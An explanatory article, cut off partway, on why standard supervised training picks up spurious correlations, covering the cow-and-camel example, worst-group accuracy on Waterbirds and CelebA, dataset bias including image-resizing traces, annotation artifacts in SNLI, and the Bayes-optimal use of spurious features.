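# Why standard training picks up meaningless correlations: the accuracy objective, the training algorithm and dataset artifacts

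## What it means for a model to learn a meaningless correlation

In supervised machine learning, a model is a program that learns to predict a label, such as the name of an animal, from an input, such as a photograph. People collect correctly labeled examples, and a training algorithm adjusts the model until its predictions match the labels. A feature is any property of the input that the model can use to make the prediction, even one that people can't see or name. A core feature, such as the animal's shape, is related to the label in the way the task intends. A spurious feature predicts the label in the collected data for some other reason, so a model that relies on it may pass its tests and then fail in use.

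The standard example is classifying photographs of cows and camels. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, imagine a training set in which most of the cows stand in green pastures and most of the camels in deserts. A neural network trained on it learns to classify green landscapes as cows and beige landscapes as camels, so it fails on an easy picture of a cow on a beach. Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization*, use a more extreme version in which every cow at test time stands in a desert and every camel in a meadow, and accuracy drops drastically.

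Arjovsky and colleagues present the case as a thought experiment, but later papers often report it as something that happened. *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* (2020), for example, credits Beery and colleagues with training a network to tell camels from cows. In fact, *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) shows three photographs of cows with the tags assigned by ClarifAI, a commercial image-tagging service. A cow on a pasture was tagged "cow" with 0.99 confidence. For a cow on a beach, the top five tags included "water" and "seashore" but no animal. A third picture, also by the water, was tagged "mammal" but not "cow". Three pictures are only anecdotal evidence, but the paper also reports a proper experiment on the problem, using wildlife cameras.

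### What standard training optimises

Training needs a measure of how wrong a prediction is. This measure is the loss: a number that is small when the model gives the correct label with confidence and large when it gives a wrong one. Standard training, which goes by the name of empirical risk minimisation (ERM), chooses the model with the lowest average loss on the training examples. With $n$ examples, where $x_i$ is an input and $y_i$ its label, a loss $\ell$ and a family $\Theta$ of possible models $\theta$, the rule is

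$$\hat{\theta}_{\text{ERM}} = \arg\min_{\theta \in \Theta} \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(\theta; (x_i, y_i)).$$

Inputs, labels and errors enter this formula. The reason why a feature predicts a label does not.

Suppose the collection holds 500 cows and 500 camels, and 95% of each stand in their usual landscape. The rule "green means cow, beige means camel" then labels 950 of the 1,000 pictures correctly. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) notes of the cow and camel example that the landscape is a very easy signal to use and that relying on it barely hurts the loss. A rule based on the animal's shape could label all 1,000 correctly and would have a lower loss. The formula alone therefore does not explain why a network would rely on the landscape when it could use the shape, and much of the disagreement about the causes of the problem starts from this point.

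### Why a held-out test does not expose the problem

A model can fit its training examples and still be useless on new ones, so developers set some examples aside before training. If the model also does well on this held-out test set, they conclude that it has learned something general. They are assuming that the training and test examples are independent draws from one source, the training distribution. They usually make this assumption true by shuffling the whole collection and splitting it at random.

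A random split divides the pictures without regard to what they show, so if 95% of the animals in the whole collection stand in their usual landscape, about 95% of those in each part will too. If 200 of the 1,000 pictures are set aside for testing, the landscape rule will get about 190 of them right. The same holds for any dataset artifact, meaning any regularity that comes from how people gathered, processed or labelled the data. The test score is a fair estimate of how the model will do on more data of the same kind, but it doesn't measure how the model will do after a distribution shift, when the data come from somewhere else.

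Shuffling also removes evidence that a correlation varies between sources of data. Arjovsky and colleagues suppose that cows stand on green pasture in 80% of the pictures from one country and in 90% of those from another. Comparing the two sets shows that the link between cows and grass varies by country, but pooling and shuffling them destroys that information. Their real-life example is MNIST, a widely used collection of handwritten digits. The original data came from different writers under different conditions, and the people who prepared MNIST mixed the writers evenly between the training and test sets.

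In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a simple network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training set, the stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules solve this task: classify by shape, by number of white pixels (the moons are smaller), or by position. All three work equally well on a test set with the same layout, so the test score doesn't show which one the network learned. When they moved the shapes to other positions, the network's accuracy fell to the level of guessing, which showed that it had learned to classify by position.

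From this they build a taxonomy of decision rules in which each class is a subset of the one before. Only some of all possible rules fit the training data, and only some of those also do well on held-out data from the same distribution. Rules that match the training examples and little else have overfitted. Among the rules that do well on held-out data, the intended solution keeps working when the data change in ways that shouldn't matter. A shortcut is a decision rule that performs well on standard benchmarks but fails to transfer to more demanding conditions.

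A wildlife camera study by Beery and colleagues suggests how much error a random split can conceal outside the laboratory. Each camera stays in one spot, so its background hardly changes. The researchers trained an image classifier on pictures from ten locations in the American Southwest, then tested it on pictures taken by the same cameras on other days and on pictures of the same species from nine new locations in the region. The error rate was 19.06% at the familiar locations and 41.04% at the new ones. Cropping each picture to a box around the animal reduced these rates to 8.14% and 19.56%, but the error rate was still more than twice as high at the new locations. Scenery was therefore probably only part of what tied the classifier to the familiar locations, since lighting and camera angle also vary with location.

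### Four groups, and the worst of them

A single average hides the failure because the pictures that would reveal it are rare, so they need to be counted separately. Two animals and two backgrounds make four groups, and with the invented numbers above, the landscape rule performs on them as follows.

| Group | Pictures | Correct under the landscape rule |
|---|---|---|
| Cows on grass | 475 | 475 |
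| Camels on sand | 475 | 475 |
| Cows on sand | 25 | 0 |
| Camels on grass | 25 | 0 |

The spurious feature agrees with the label in the majority groups, cows on grass and camels on sand, and disagrees with it in the minority groups, cows on sand and camels on grass. Worst-group accuracy is the model's lowest accuracy on any group. Here it is 0%, while average accuracy is 95%.

If a new dataset contains the four groups in proportions $q_1, \dots, q_4$, the expected accuracy on it is the weighted average $\sum_g q_g \, \text{acc}_g$, which cannot be lower than the lowest $\text{acc}_g$. Worst-group accuracy is therefore a lower bound on expected accuracy under any shift that changes only the mix of the groups. The bound doesn't cover changes within a group, such as a new breed of cow. Measuring worst-group accuracy also requires someone to have identified the spurious feature beforehand and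 recorded it for each test picture.

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) set up two datasets this way in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, and both have since become standard tests. They built the first, Waterbirds, by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto new backgrounds. In the training set, 95% of the waterbirds appear against water and 95% of the landbirds against land, and only 56 of the 4,795 pictures show a waterbird on land. The second, CelebA, is an existing collection of celebrity photographs. The label is hair colour, blond or dark, and the spurious feature is gender. Only 1,387 of the 162,770 training pictures show blond men.

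Sagawa and colleagues then trained ResNet50, a common image network, on each dataset with ERM. On Waterbirds it reached an average test accuracy of 97.3% and a worst-group accuracy of 60.0%. On CelebA it reached 94.8% and 41.1%, so its worst-group accuracy was below that of random guessing. On the training images, the same networks scored at least 99.9% even in their worst group, so they had fitted the rare training examples without learning a rule that works for new ones.

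In the Waterbirds test set, the researchers gave each kind of bird equal numbers of land and water backgrounds, because the rare groups would otherwise have been too small to measure. To compute the average, they weighted each group by its share of the training data. The 97.3% therefore reflects the training set's skewed mix of groups, and a plain average over the test pictures would be lower.

### What "spurious" means

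A meadow clearly does not make an animal a cow, but it is harder to say in general what makes a correlation spurious. Researchers use the word "spurious" in several senses.

In statistics, a correlation is spurious if neither quantity causes the other and the link comes from chance or a third factor. *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021) applies this idea to machine learning by requiring a factor that is informative about both the features and the label in the training data. But few researchers in the field use this causal definition. In *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, Bell and Wang (2024) reviewed 287 papers on the subject and found the definition in 12 (4%). One reason is that establishing a cause normally requires changing one thing and watching the other, which a fixed set of photographs does not allow.

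In a looser sense, a correlation is meaningless if a feature tends to occur with a label for no apparent reason. Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, call such correlations "ingenuine". They cite the word "cat" in SNLI, a collection of sentence pairs labelled by how the second sentence relates to the first. "Cat" is correlated with the label "contradiction", though contradiction has nothing to do with cats. They concede that judging which correlations are ingenuine is subjective. The word "not" is also correlated with "contradiction", and many readers would find that reasonable.

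Most commonly, in 126 of the papers Bell and Wang reviewed, "spurious" means that the correlation fails to hold in new contexts. Arjovsky and colleagues, for example, call a correlation spurious if we do not expect it to hold in the future as it did in the past. Bell and Wang object that researchers rarely say which new contexts they mean. One can construct data that breaks any correlation, so without a stated range of conditions, every correlation would count as spurious. Some language researchers come close to this by treating every correlation between a single word and a label as suspect.

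Finally, a correlation may count as spurious because it makes no sense to people. Bell and Wang found 53 papers that expect a model to use the cues a person would use. Image networks can pick up fine patterns that are almost invisible to the human eye. Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge that this criterion is awkward in medicine, where we may want a system that improves on human judgement.

A correlation can be spurious in one of these senses but not in another. Bell and Wang give the example of tides and moonlight. The phase of the moon drives both the tidal range and the brightness of the night, and neither of those affects the other, so their correlation is spurious in the causal sense. But it is also stable, so a model that predicted tides from the brightness of the night might do fairly well even in new contexts. Conversely, the word "amazing" in a film review signals approval because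 of what it means, but it misleads when the reviewer is sarcastic, so Schwartz and Stanovsky note that some would call even this feature spurious. In *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, Joshi, Pan and He (2022) separate features that have no effect on the label from features that affect it without fully determining it, and argue that the latter are more common in language tasks.

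*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (Steinmann, Divo and colleagues, 2024) avoids some of these difficulties by defining spurious correlations relative to a task. A correlation between the label and an input feature is spurious if the feature isn't relevant to solving the task in the intended way. When the task is to classify birds by their appearance, the background is a spurious feature, but it would be relevant, and the plumage spurious, if the task were to classify them by habitat. This definition doesn't depend on how strong the correlation is. *The Clever Hans Mirage* (Ye and colleagues, 2024) instead requires the spurious attribute to be "non-predictive" of the label, which would exclude a background that matched the label every time.

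Steinmann and colleagues also distinguish a spurious correlation, which is in the data, from a shortcut, which arises only when a model bases its decisions on that correlation. They divide spurious correlations by origin. World-induced correlations exist in nature (waterbirds do spend more time near water), while sampling-induced ones come from how the data was collected, as when only the waterbird pictures carry a photographer's signature. The cow example is hard to classify, because Arjovsky and colleagues attribute the green pastures to selection bias, while Geirhos and colleagues point out that grazing cows are usually surrounded by grass. If Geirhos and colleagues are right, even a random sample of the world's cows would contain the correlation.

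There are four candidates for what is at fault when a model learns such a correlation. The first is data collection, which gives the examples regularities that are not part of the task. The second is the accuracy objective, which rewards any feature that lowers the average error, for whatever reason. The third is the training algorithm, which can settle on a spurious feature even where a core feature would have predicted every label correctly. The fourth is people's expectation that predictive signals should make sense to them, since some signals that look meaningless are real properties of the things in question.

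## The case that data collection is at fault

A model trained to predict labels can learn only from the examples people give it. If it picks up a meaningless correlation, the correlation was already in the data because of how someone chose the sources, instructed the annotators or processed the files. On this view, the model has learned the dataset's patterns correctly, but the dataset is not a fair sample of the world. The best support for this view is that researchers have found many regularities in image and text datasets and traced them to particular decisions in how the datasets were made.

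### Telling image datasets apart

If several photo collections were all fair samples of the visual world, it would be very hard to tell which one a photo came from. Torralba and Efros (2011), in *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias*, tested this with "Name That Dataset". They trained a simple classifier to name the source of an image, using 1,000 random images from each of 12 collections used in object recognition. It was right on 39% of new images, compared with 8% for guessing, and its accuracy was still rising as they added training images.

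Some of this is unsurprising, since some collections focused on city scenes and others on single objects. Torralba and Efros therefore repeated the test using only cars. They cropped the cars from the pictures in five collections and trained a classifier to identify which collection each car came from. It was right 61% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Caltech-101 had mostly side views of cars, ImageNet had relatively many racing cars, and in LabelMe small objects often hid part of the car.

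These differences matter when a model is used on pictures from another collection. Torralba and Efros trained car classifiers on each of six collections and tested each classifier on all six. They measured average precision, which rewards a classifier for ranking the pictures with cars above those without. The mean score was 53.4% on the classifier's own collection and 27.5% on the others. However, classifiers for "person" trained on two of the collections, PASCAL and ImageNet, scored better on average on the other collections than on their own, because some of the others were easier.

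Torralba and Efros suggest several causes. Collectors choose particular websites and search terms, photographers tend to frame an object in the same few ways, and labellers disagree about where one category ends and the next begins. A car classifier also learns what a car is partly from pictures without cars, and each dataset has its own small sample of those. When the researchers tested car and person detectors against pictures without the object from all six datasets combined, performance fell by about 20% for those trained on three popular datasets.

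Over the next decade, collections grew much larger and more varied. Liu and He (2024), in *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, repeated the test to see whether this had reduced the bias. Their main experiment used YFCC (100 million images from the photo-sharing site Flickr), CC (12 million images with text from across the internet) and DataComp (a billion images with text from Common Crawl, an archive of web pages). They trained a neural network on a million images from each. It correctly identified the source of 84.7% of new images, compared with 33.3% for random guessing.

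They also gave the task to 20 volunteers, researchers with a background in machine learning, who could browse the labelled training images for as long as they liked. The volunteers averaged 45.4%. The main network had 27 million parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, but a version with only about 7,000 still scored 72.4%.

A control experiment makes these results strong evidence for the data collection view. Liu and He split a single collection, YFCC, at random into three "pseudo-datasets" and trained a network to tell them apart. With few enough training images, the network could memorise which pseudo-dataset each one came from, but its accuracy on new images stayed at about 33%, which is chance. The network learned a pattern that worked on new images only when the datasets had been collected differently.

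The scores also vary with how the collections were made. Liu and He tried all 20 ways of choosing three collections out of six, and accuracy exceeded 80% in 16 of them. The other four scored between 62.8% and 72.1%. They are the only combinations that include both DataComp and LAION, which both draw their images from Common Crawl.

### The traces of resizing

None of this shows what the networks were using. Liu and He tested whether the networks relied on invisible traces of image processing, such as file compression. They distorted the colours of all the images, added noise, blurred them or reduced their resolution, and trained a new network each time. Accuracy stayed above 75% in every case except at 32 by 32 pixels, where it was 68.4%. Liu and He inferred that the networks were using more than low-level traces. The features learned from naming datasets also helped somewhat with recognising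 objects. A simple classifier built on them reached 27.7% accuracy on ImageNet's thousand categories, compared with 6.7% when built on the features of an untrained network.

Saleknia and Sabokrou dispute this reading in *What Are We Really Measuring?* (2026). They found it odd that a network with 7,000 parameters could beat human experts at a task that supposedly requires understanding what is in the pictures. They noticed that the collections differ in the typical size of their images. Most images about 100 pixels across come from DataComp, while CC is more common at 640 pixels. An image network usually needs inputs of one fixed size, here 224 by 224 pixels, so software first shrinks or enlarges every picture. It calculates new pixels from neighbouring old ones, which leaves traces of the original size.

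Saleknia and Sabokrou trained three networks of different designs to tell YFCC, CC and DataComp apart, then ran several experiments to see how much these traces mattered.

| | ConvNeXt V2 | MViTv2 | EfficientVit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on ordinary images | 84.21% | 86.53% | 85.01% |
| Accuracy after two-step resizing | 70.91% | 68.36% | 71.64% |
| Accuracy on resizing residues alone | 88.46% | 89.37% | 88.87% |
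| Meaningless 100-pixel images assigned to DataComp, out of 1,000 | 808 | 746 | 831 |
| Meaningless 640-pixel images assigned to CC, out of 1,000 | 510 | 493 | 571 |

The last two rows come from the most direct experiment. The researchers generated textures by computer that depict nothing, 1,000 at each of two sizes, and gave them to the trained networks. If a network relied only on what a picture shows, the size should not affect its answer. All three networks assigned most of the small textures to DataComp and about half of the large ones to CC. The effect is much clearer for the small images.

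For two-step resizing, they shrank every picture to 112 by 112 pixels and enlarged it again to weaken the traces of its original size. Accuracy fell by 13 to 18 percentage points. Shrinking also destroys real detail, so the traces may not account for the whole drop. To isolate the traces, they shrank each picture, restored it to its original size and took the difference between the restored and original versions, which left only what resizing had changed. Networks trained on these residues did better than networks trained on the photographs. The residues still contain faint outlines of objects, because resizing changes sharp edges most. But if the networks had relied mainly on content, those trained on the photographs should have scored higher.

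Saleknia and Sabokrou argue that the earlier tests with noise and altered colours disrupted traces of compression and colour but not of resizing. Their explanation fits less well with Liu and He's 68.4% accuracy on images of 32 by 32 pixels, which retain little fine detail. Some of the signal must come from what the pictures show, and they tried to measure how much.

For this they used DINOv2, a network trained without labels to give different crops of the same picture the same description. They converted each image into DINOv2's numerical description and used a standard algorithm to sort the images into three clusters, with no information about which collection each image came from. Then they matched clusters to collections in the way that gave the highest accuracy, which was 46.95%, where chance is 33.3%. The same procedure scored 81.80% on CIFAR-10, a standard set of pictures of ten kinds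 of object, so it can find differences in content when they are large. Larger versions of DINOv2 did no better on the three web collections.

The clustering score probably understates the differences in content, because clustering picks out only the most prominent groupings. When the researchers trained a simple classifier on the same descriptions, labeled by source, it identified the source correctly 66.91% of the time. That figure overstates the differences in content, because the descriptions still contain traces of image size. In a separate test, the same kind of classifier distinguished DataComp images from sharpened copies of the same images 76.61% of the time.

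The remaining differences in content are easy to understand. Among the correctly clustered images, those from CC mostly showed people, clothing and indoor scenes, those from DataComp showed products and logos, and those from YFCC showed landscapes, streets and vehicles. Liu and He's volunteers had also mentioned products for DataComp and scenery for YFCC.

The choice of sources introduced both the content signal and the resizing signal, so their relative sizes make little difference to the question of blame. But the resizing traces show that collectors can unintentionally build a strong regularity into a dataset without being able to see it. Saleknia and Sabokrou also expect that a classifier deprived of one such trace would find another, and they compare removing the traces to a game of whac-a-mole.

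### When the source goes with the label

Traces of a data source do harm when the source correlates with the label, for example when most of the sick patients in a collection come from one hospital and most of the healthy ones from another. *SHORTKIT-ML*, a paper on detecting shortcuts in medical imaging, mentions a case in which knowing which scanner was used was enough to predict the hip-fracture labels perfectly. It also mentions models that used chest drains as a sign of pneumothorax, or collapsed lung. Drains treat this condition, so a model that relies on them will do best on patients who have already been diagnosed.

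*Identifying Bias in Deep Neural Networks Using Image Transforms* (Erukude, Joshi and Shamir, 2024) describes experiments in which Dhar and Shamir looked for such signals by cutting a seemingly blank 20-by-20-pixel square from the background of each image and training a network on the squares alone. On Kvasir, a collection of endoscopic images, the network chose the right class about 30.75% of the time, against 12.5% for guessing. On Yale Faces B, a collection of portraits, it identified the person about 87.8% of the time, against 3.57% for guessing, even though the squares contained no part of a face. The signal presumably comes from the equipment, the lighting or the imaging session.

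These experiments show that the signal is available, but not that a network will use it when the face or the tissue is also visible. Other evidence suggests that networks often do. Erukude and colleagues cite work by Majeed and colleagues on chest X-rays and COVID-19, which mapped the parts of each image that most influenced the prediction. These were the lungs in only a few cases. Some lay outside the body, and some overlapped with text printed on the X-ray. *Mask of Truth*, which compared networks' performance with different parts of medical images covered up, also found strong evidence that networks rely on irrelevant regions of chest X-rays. The same comparison gave no sign of a shortcut in glaucoma detection, but the study warns that a network can rely on the right region and still use the wrong feature there.

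### Answering from half of the question

Researchers can trace some artifacts in language data to the instructions that the collectors wrote. For SNLI, the collection of sentence pairs in which the word "cat" is correlated with contradiction, crowd workers were shown a photo caption (the premise) and asked to write three new sentences (the hypotheses). One had to be definitely true given the premise (entailment), one possibly true (neutral) and one definitely false (contradiction). A model has to work out which of the three relations holds between a premise and a hypothesis, so the hypothesis alone should be of little use.

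Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple text classifier on the hypotheses without the premises in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*. The classifier used only which words and pairs of adjacent words occurred. It classified 67.0% of the SNLI test examples correctly, compared with 34.3% for always choosing the most common label. On MultiNLI, a later dataset that used the same procedure with more varied texts, it scored 53.9% and 52.3% on the two test sets, compared with about 35% for the most common label.

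The telltale words suggest that the workers found quick ways to write the sentences. For a sentence that had to be true, they replaced "dog" with "animal" or "beach" with "outdoors". For one that might be true, they added a detail or a purpose that the caption didn't mention. For one that had to be false, they used words such as "nobody" and "never", or described people as sleeping, which contradicts any activity. "Cat" probably became a sign of contradiction because many of the photos showed dogs.

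The length of a hypothesis was also a clue to its label. Half of the hypotheses with at least 12 words or punctuation marks were neutral, while about half of those with five or fewer were entailments. Some workers seem to have produced entailments by deleting words from the premise. In 8.8% of the entailed hypotheses, every word also appears in the premise, compared with 0.2% for the other two labels.

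Some of these habits may have started with the collectors. The SNLI guidelines gave the workers one example, a caption about two dogs running through a field. The sample entailment was "There are animals outdoors", which changes the dogs to animals and the field to the outdoors, and drops the number. The sample neutral sentence had puppies running "to catch a stick", which adds a purpose. Gururangan and colleagues think this example probably primed the workers.

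They also point out that artifacts don't make any individual example wrong. A worker who wrote "Nobody is outside" under a picture of a crowded street produced a valid contradiction. The fault is in the mix of examples, so checking the labels one at a time would not reveal it.

To see whether models that read both sentences also depended on these clues, Gururangan and colleagues divided the test examples into "easy" ones, which the hypothesis-only classifier got right, and "hard" ones, which it got wrong. They then tested three of the leading models of the time. The best scored 86.5% on the whole SNLI test set, 93.4% on the easy examples and 72.7% on the hard ones. Gururangan and colleagues concluded that the models relied heavily on the artifacts. The hard examples may also be harder for other reasons, so this reliance may not explain the whole gap of about 21 points.

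The amount of leakage depends on how people make the data. According to *Avoiding the Hypothesis-Only Bias in Natural Language Inference via Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2020), Poliak and colleagues compared inference datasets in 2018 and found the largest hypothesis-only bias in those where people had been asked to write sentences, such as SNLI and MultiNLI. Also in 2018, Tsuchiya found that hypotheses alone gave a significant advantage on SNLI but not on SICK, another inference dataset.

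Human haste can't be the whole explanation, because language models produce similar artifacts. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) used language models instead of crowd workers to write the hypotheses. A classifier trained only on SNLI's human-written hypotheses was right 88% of the time on GPT-4's hypotheses, compared with 72% on SNLI itself, so GPT-4's sentences seem to contain many of the same clues in a stronger form. SNLI is still in use with its artifacts. In *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026), the strongest signs of contradiction for a hypothesis-only model were still "not", "nobody", "no" and "never".

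### How a slight bias becomes a detectable artifact

Much weaker habits than these can produce artifacts in a dataset. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues show this in *Competency Problems* (2021) with a simple model of biased data collection. They start from an ideal they call a competency problem, a task in which no single feature on its own gives any information about the label. If classifying film reviews as positive or negative were such a task, half of the reviews containing any given word would be positive and half negative. A model could find the right label only by considering how the words combine.

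Now suppose that an annotator draws reviews from this ideal source but finds one pairing unnatural, such as the word "amazing" in a negative review. Whenever that pairing comes up, the annotator rejects the review with probability $r$ and draws another. Before any rejections, half of the reviews with "amazing" are positive and half are negative. All of the positive ones survive, but only a share $1-r$ of the negative ones. Among the reviews that contain "amazing" and end up in the dataset, the proportion of positive ones is therefore

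$$p = \frac{\frac{1}{2}}{\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2}(1-r)} = \frac{1}{2-r}.$$

If the annotator never rejects the pairing, $p$ is one half, and if the annotator always rejects it, $p$ is 1. The value of $p$ does not depend on the size of the dataset. In a sample of $n$ reviews that contain the word, the observed proportion $\hat{p}$ varies around $p$ by chance, with variance $p(1-p)/n$. Collecting more reviews reduces this variation, but it brings $\hat{p}$ closer to $p$, not to one half.

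Whether anyone would notice the bias is a separate question, and here the size of the dataset does matter. The usual test statistic compares the observed proportion with one half and divides the difference by the amount of variation that chance alone would produce:

$$z = \frac{\hat{p} - \frac{1}{2}}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{4n}}}.$$

Putting the expected value $1/(2-r)$ in place of $\hat{p}$ gives $z = \sqrt{n}\,\frac{r}{2-r}$, which grows with the square root of the number of occurrences.

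If an annotator rejects the pairing one time in ten, then $r = 0.1$ and $p = 1/1.9$, or about 0.526, a bias too small to notice by reading the reviews. After 100 occurrences of the word, $z$ is typically about 0.5, well within the range of chance. After 1,000 it is about 1.7. It reaches 5 at 9,025 occurrences, because the square root of 9,025 is 95 and $95 \times 0.1/1.9 = 5$. Gardner and colleagues required roughly this level in their analysis of SNLI. They were testing 28,000 words at once, so they set a strict threshold that few would pass by luck.

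Larger datasets will therefore show more detectable artifacts, even if the annotators are no more biased. Gardner and colleagues found far fewer artifacts when they ran the same test on a random sample of about a quarter of SNLI. But a detectable artifact is not necessarily a strong one. In the example, "amazing" still appears in a negative review 47% of the time, however many reviews the collectors gather.

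In the full SNLI dataset, a very large number of words passed the threshold, including common ones that hardly anyone would suspect. For example, "for" and "to" correlate with the neutral label, and "there" and "near" correlate with entailment. Earlier researchers had ranked words by how strongly each predicted a label, which overlooks frequent words with a slight bias.

Gardner and colleagues then tested whether trained models had learned these slight biases. They gave a language model trained on SNLI a single word as either the premise or the hypothesis and left the other sentence empty. An unbiased model should have no reason to prefer one label because of that word. For each label, they compared the 50 words with the highest test statistics with the 50 that had the lowest. The high-scoring words raised the model's average probability for their label by 14.7 percentage points for entailment,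 12.5 for contradiction and 7.9 for neutral.

On RTE, an inference dataset about a hundredth the size of SNLI, the difference for entailment was only 2.2 points. Gardner and colleagues think this is probably because RTE has less data, though they also used a different language model for it. They acknowledge that one-word inputs are very unnatural and may not show how a model treats the same words in a full sentence.

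The rejection model is also a simplification. It assumes only that the outcome looks roughly as if annotators drew and discarded examples, not that they really did. In its basic form it has one bias per word, whereas the biases of many annotators could partly cancel out. A bias they share would remain, such as one they all got from the same example about dogs in a field.

### Correlations that nobody put there

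The model of biased collection assumes that an unbiased source would contain no link between a single word and a label. Gardner and colleagues defend this as the right standard for language, arguing that every correlation between a simple feature and a label is spurious in a task meant to require understanding. They accept that "amazing" really is more common in positive reviews, and that a system built only to sort reviews should use the word. But a model can do so without understanding how a review expresses an opinion, so they want the correlation removed from any test of understanding.

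Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, replies that almost all ordinary language fails this standard, including text produced without biased annotators. He considers short restaurant reviews made up of a subject ("the pizza" or "the sushi"), a verb that may be negated ("was" or "wasn't") and an adjective ("great" or "disappointing"). Only the verb and the adjective determine whether the review is positive. For none of the three parts to predict the label on its own, reviewers must like pizza and sushi equally, negation must be as common in positive reviews as in negative ones, and positive adjectives must be as common in negative reviews as in positive ones.

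The last two conditions hold together only if exactly half of the reviews of each kind use negation, so that people write "wasn't disappointing" as often as "was great". Suppose that 90% of positive reviews use the plain form "was great" and 90% of negative ones use "was disappointing", with the rest negated. The word "great" then appears in 90% of the positive reviews and only 10% of the negative ones ("wasn't great"), so it strongly predicts the label even though no one has rejected anything. A larger grammar would add more conditions of this kind, so a body of text in which no word predicts the label would be extremely rare.

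Eisenstein agrees that some of these correlations are harmful, and he uses a causal test to identify them. If the reviewers happen to prefer pizza, "pizza" will predict a positive review, but changing "pizza" to "sushi" in a given review would not change its verdict. A model that relies on the word will fail on reviews by people with other tastes. Changing "great" to "disappointing" does change the verdict, so a model should use that word. Counting words and labels cannot distinguish the two cases. That requires knowledge of the subject, such as knowing that a review's verdict doesn't depend on which actors are in the film. Eisenstein argues that any meaningful definition of a spurious correlation requires such knowledge.

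His objection weakens the case against the collectors for words that contribute to the meaning, but not for image sizes, blank corners and the word "cat", which have no bearing on the right answer. Some correlations are of both kinds. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* gives the example of "not" in inference data. If someone deletes the word from the hypothesis "The differential will not grow", a reader can no longer tell what the label should be, so even a perfect model has to use it. But crowd workers also habitually used negation to write contradictions, which made the link between "not" and that label stronger than the word's meaning would justify. Better instructions could have reduced that excess, but not the part of the correlation that comes from the language itself.

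## The case that the accuracy objective is at fault

Because some of these correlations come from the language itself, a second view blames the developers' choice of training objective rather than the people who collected the data. Empirical risk minimization (ERM) rewards a model only for lowering its average error, so a model that lowers it by relying on an image's background is doing what it was trained to do.

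### The best possible rule

The main argument for this view concerns the Bayes-optimal predictor, the rule with the lowest possible expected error on a given distribution. For each input $x$, it chooses the label that is most probable given everything in the input:

$$f^*(x) = \arg\max_y P(y \mid x).$$

If even the most accurate possible rule uses a spurious feature, the cause can't be a shortage of data or a poor training algorithm. The lowest error achievable with both core and spurious features is no higher than the lowest achievable with core features alone, because a rule can always ignore the spurious ones. It is strictly lower if the spurious features sometimes change which label is more probable.

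Suppose two labels are equally common and each of three features points to one of them. In the training distribution, the core feature points to the right label 80% of the time, and each of the two spurious features does so 70% of the time. The features are independent given the label, so an error in one doesn't make an error in another more likely.

Each feature's weight as evidence is its log-odds, the natural logarithm of the chance that the feature is right divided by the chance that it is wrong. This is $\ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.386$ for the core feature and $\ln(0.7/0.3) = 0.847$ for each spurious feature. Because the features are independent given the label, their log-odds add up. The two spurious features together (1.695) outweigh the core feature, but neither does alone, so the best rule follows the core feature unless both spurious features point the other way.

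| Case | Best rule's answer | Share of training distribution | Share if the spurious features reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core right, at least one spurious right | Right | 72.8% | 40.8% |
| Core right, both spurious wrong | Wrong | 7.2% | 39.2% |
| Core wrong, both spurious right | Right | 9.8% | 1.8% |
| Core wrong, at least one spurious wrong | Wrong | 10.2% | 18.2% |

The rule misclassifies 7.2% of the examples that the core feature alone gets right, as a share of all examples, and correctly classifies another 9.8% that the core feature gets wrong, so accuracy rises from 80% to 82.6%. If the spurious features reverse in new data, so that each is right only 30% of the time, the rule's accuracy falls to 42.6%, which is worse than guessing, while the core feature alone would still score 80%.

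A much smaller change cancels the 2.6-point gain. If each spurious feature is right with probability $s$, the rule's accuracy is $1.6s - 0.6s^2$, which drops below 80% once $s$ falls from 70% to less than two thirds.

With a single spurious feature, the most accurate rule would give the same answers as the core feature. But classifiers usually train on log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the right label, which rewards better probabilities as well as better answers. When the two features agree, their label has a probability of 90%. When they disagree, the core feature's label has a probability of 63%. A model that adjusts its probabilities to match lowers its average loss from 0.500 to 0.447, so training favors using the spurious feature even though it never changes the model's answer.

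Using spurious features is not a mistake if the model is only used on data from the training distribution. *The Role of Causal Features in Strategic Classification for Robustness and Alignment* (2026), which studies people who change their features in response to a classifier, describes a tradeoff between losing information by ignoring spurious features and losing accuracy by using them when their relation to the label changes. In its simulations, the loss from using spurious features was clearly larger when people could change them much more easily than the causal ones.

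*Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) derives what reliance costs in the case of squared error. Let $h(z)$ be the model's prediction from all the features $z$, and let $\bar{h}(z_{\text{core}})$ be the average of its predictions over the spurious feature, with the core feature held fixed. If the spurious feature adds no information about the label $y$ in the new data, then

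$$\mathbb{E}\big[(h(z)-y)^2\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[(\bar{h}(z_{\text{core}})-y)^2\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[(h(z)-\bar{h}(z_{\text{core}}))^2\big].$$

The last term is the variation in the output that the spurious feature causes, and it can only add to the error. The training data contain no sign of this added error, because the spurious feature does carry information about the label in those data.

### The noisier the core feature, the greater the reliance

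Arjovsky and colleagues give an example in which one can calculate the weight on the spurious feature exactly. A core variable $X_1$ determines the quantity $Y$, apart from random noise with variance $\sigma^2$. A spurious variable $X_2$ is a copy of $Y$ with noise of variance 1, so it predicts $Y$ without influencing it. The prediction with the lowest expected squared error is

$$\hat{Y} = \frac{1}{\sigma^2+1}X_1 + \frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2+1}X_2.$$

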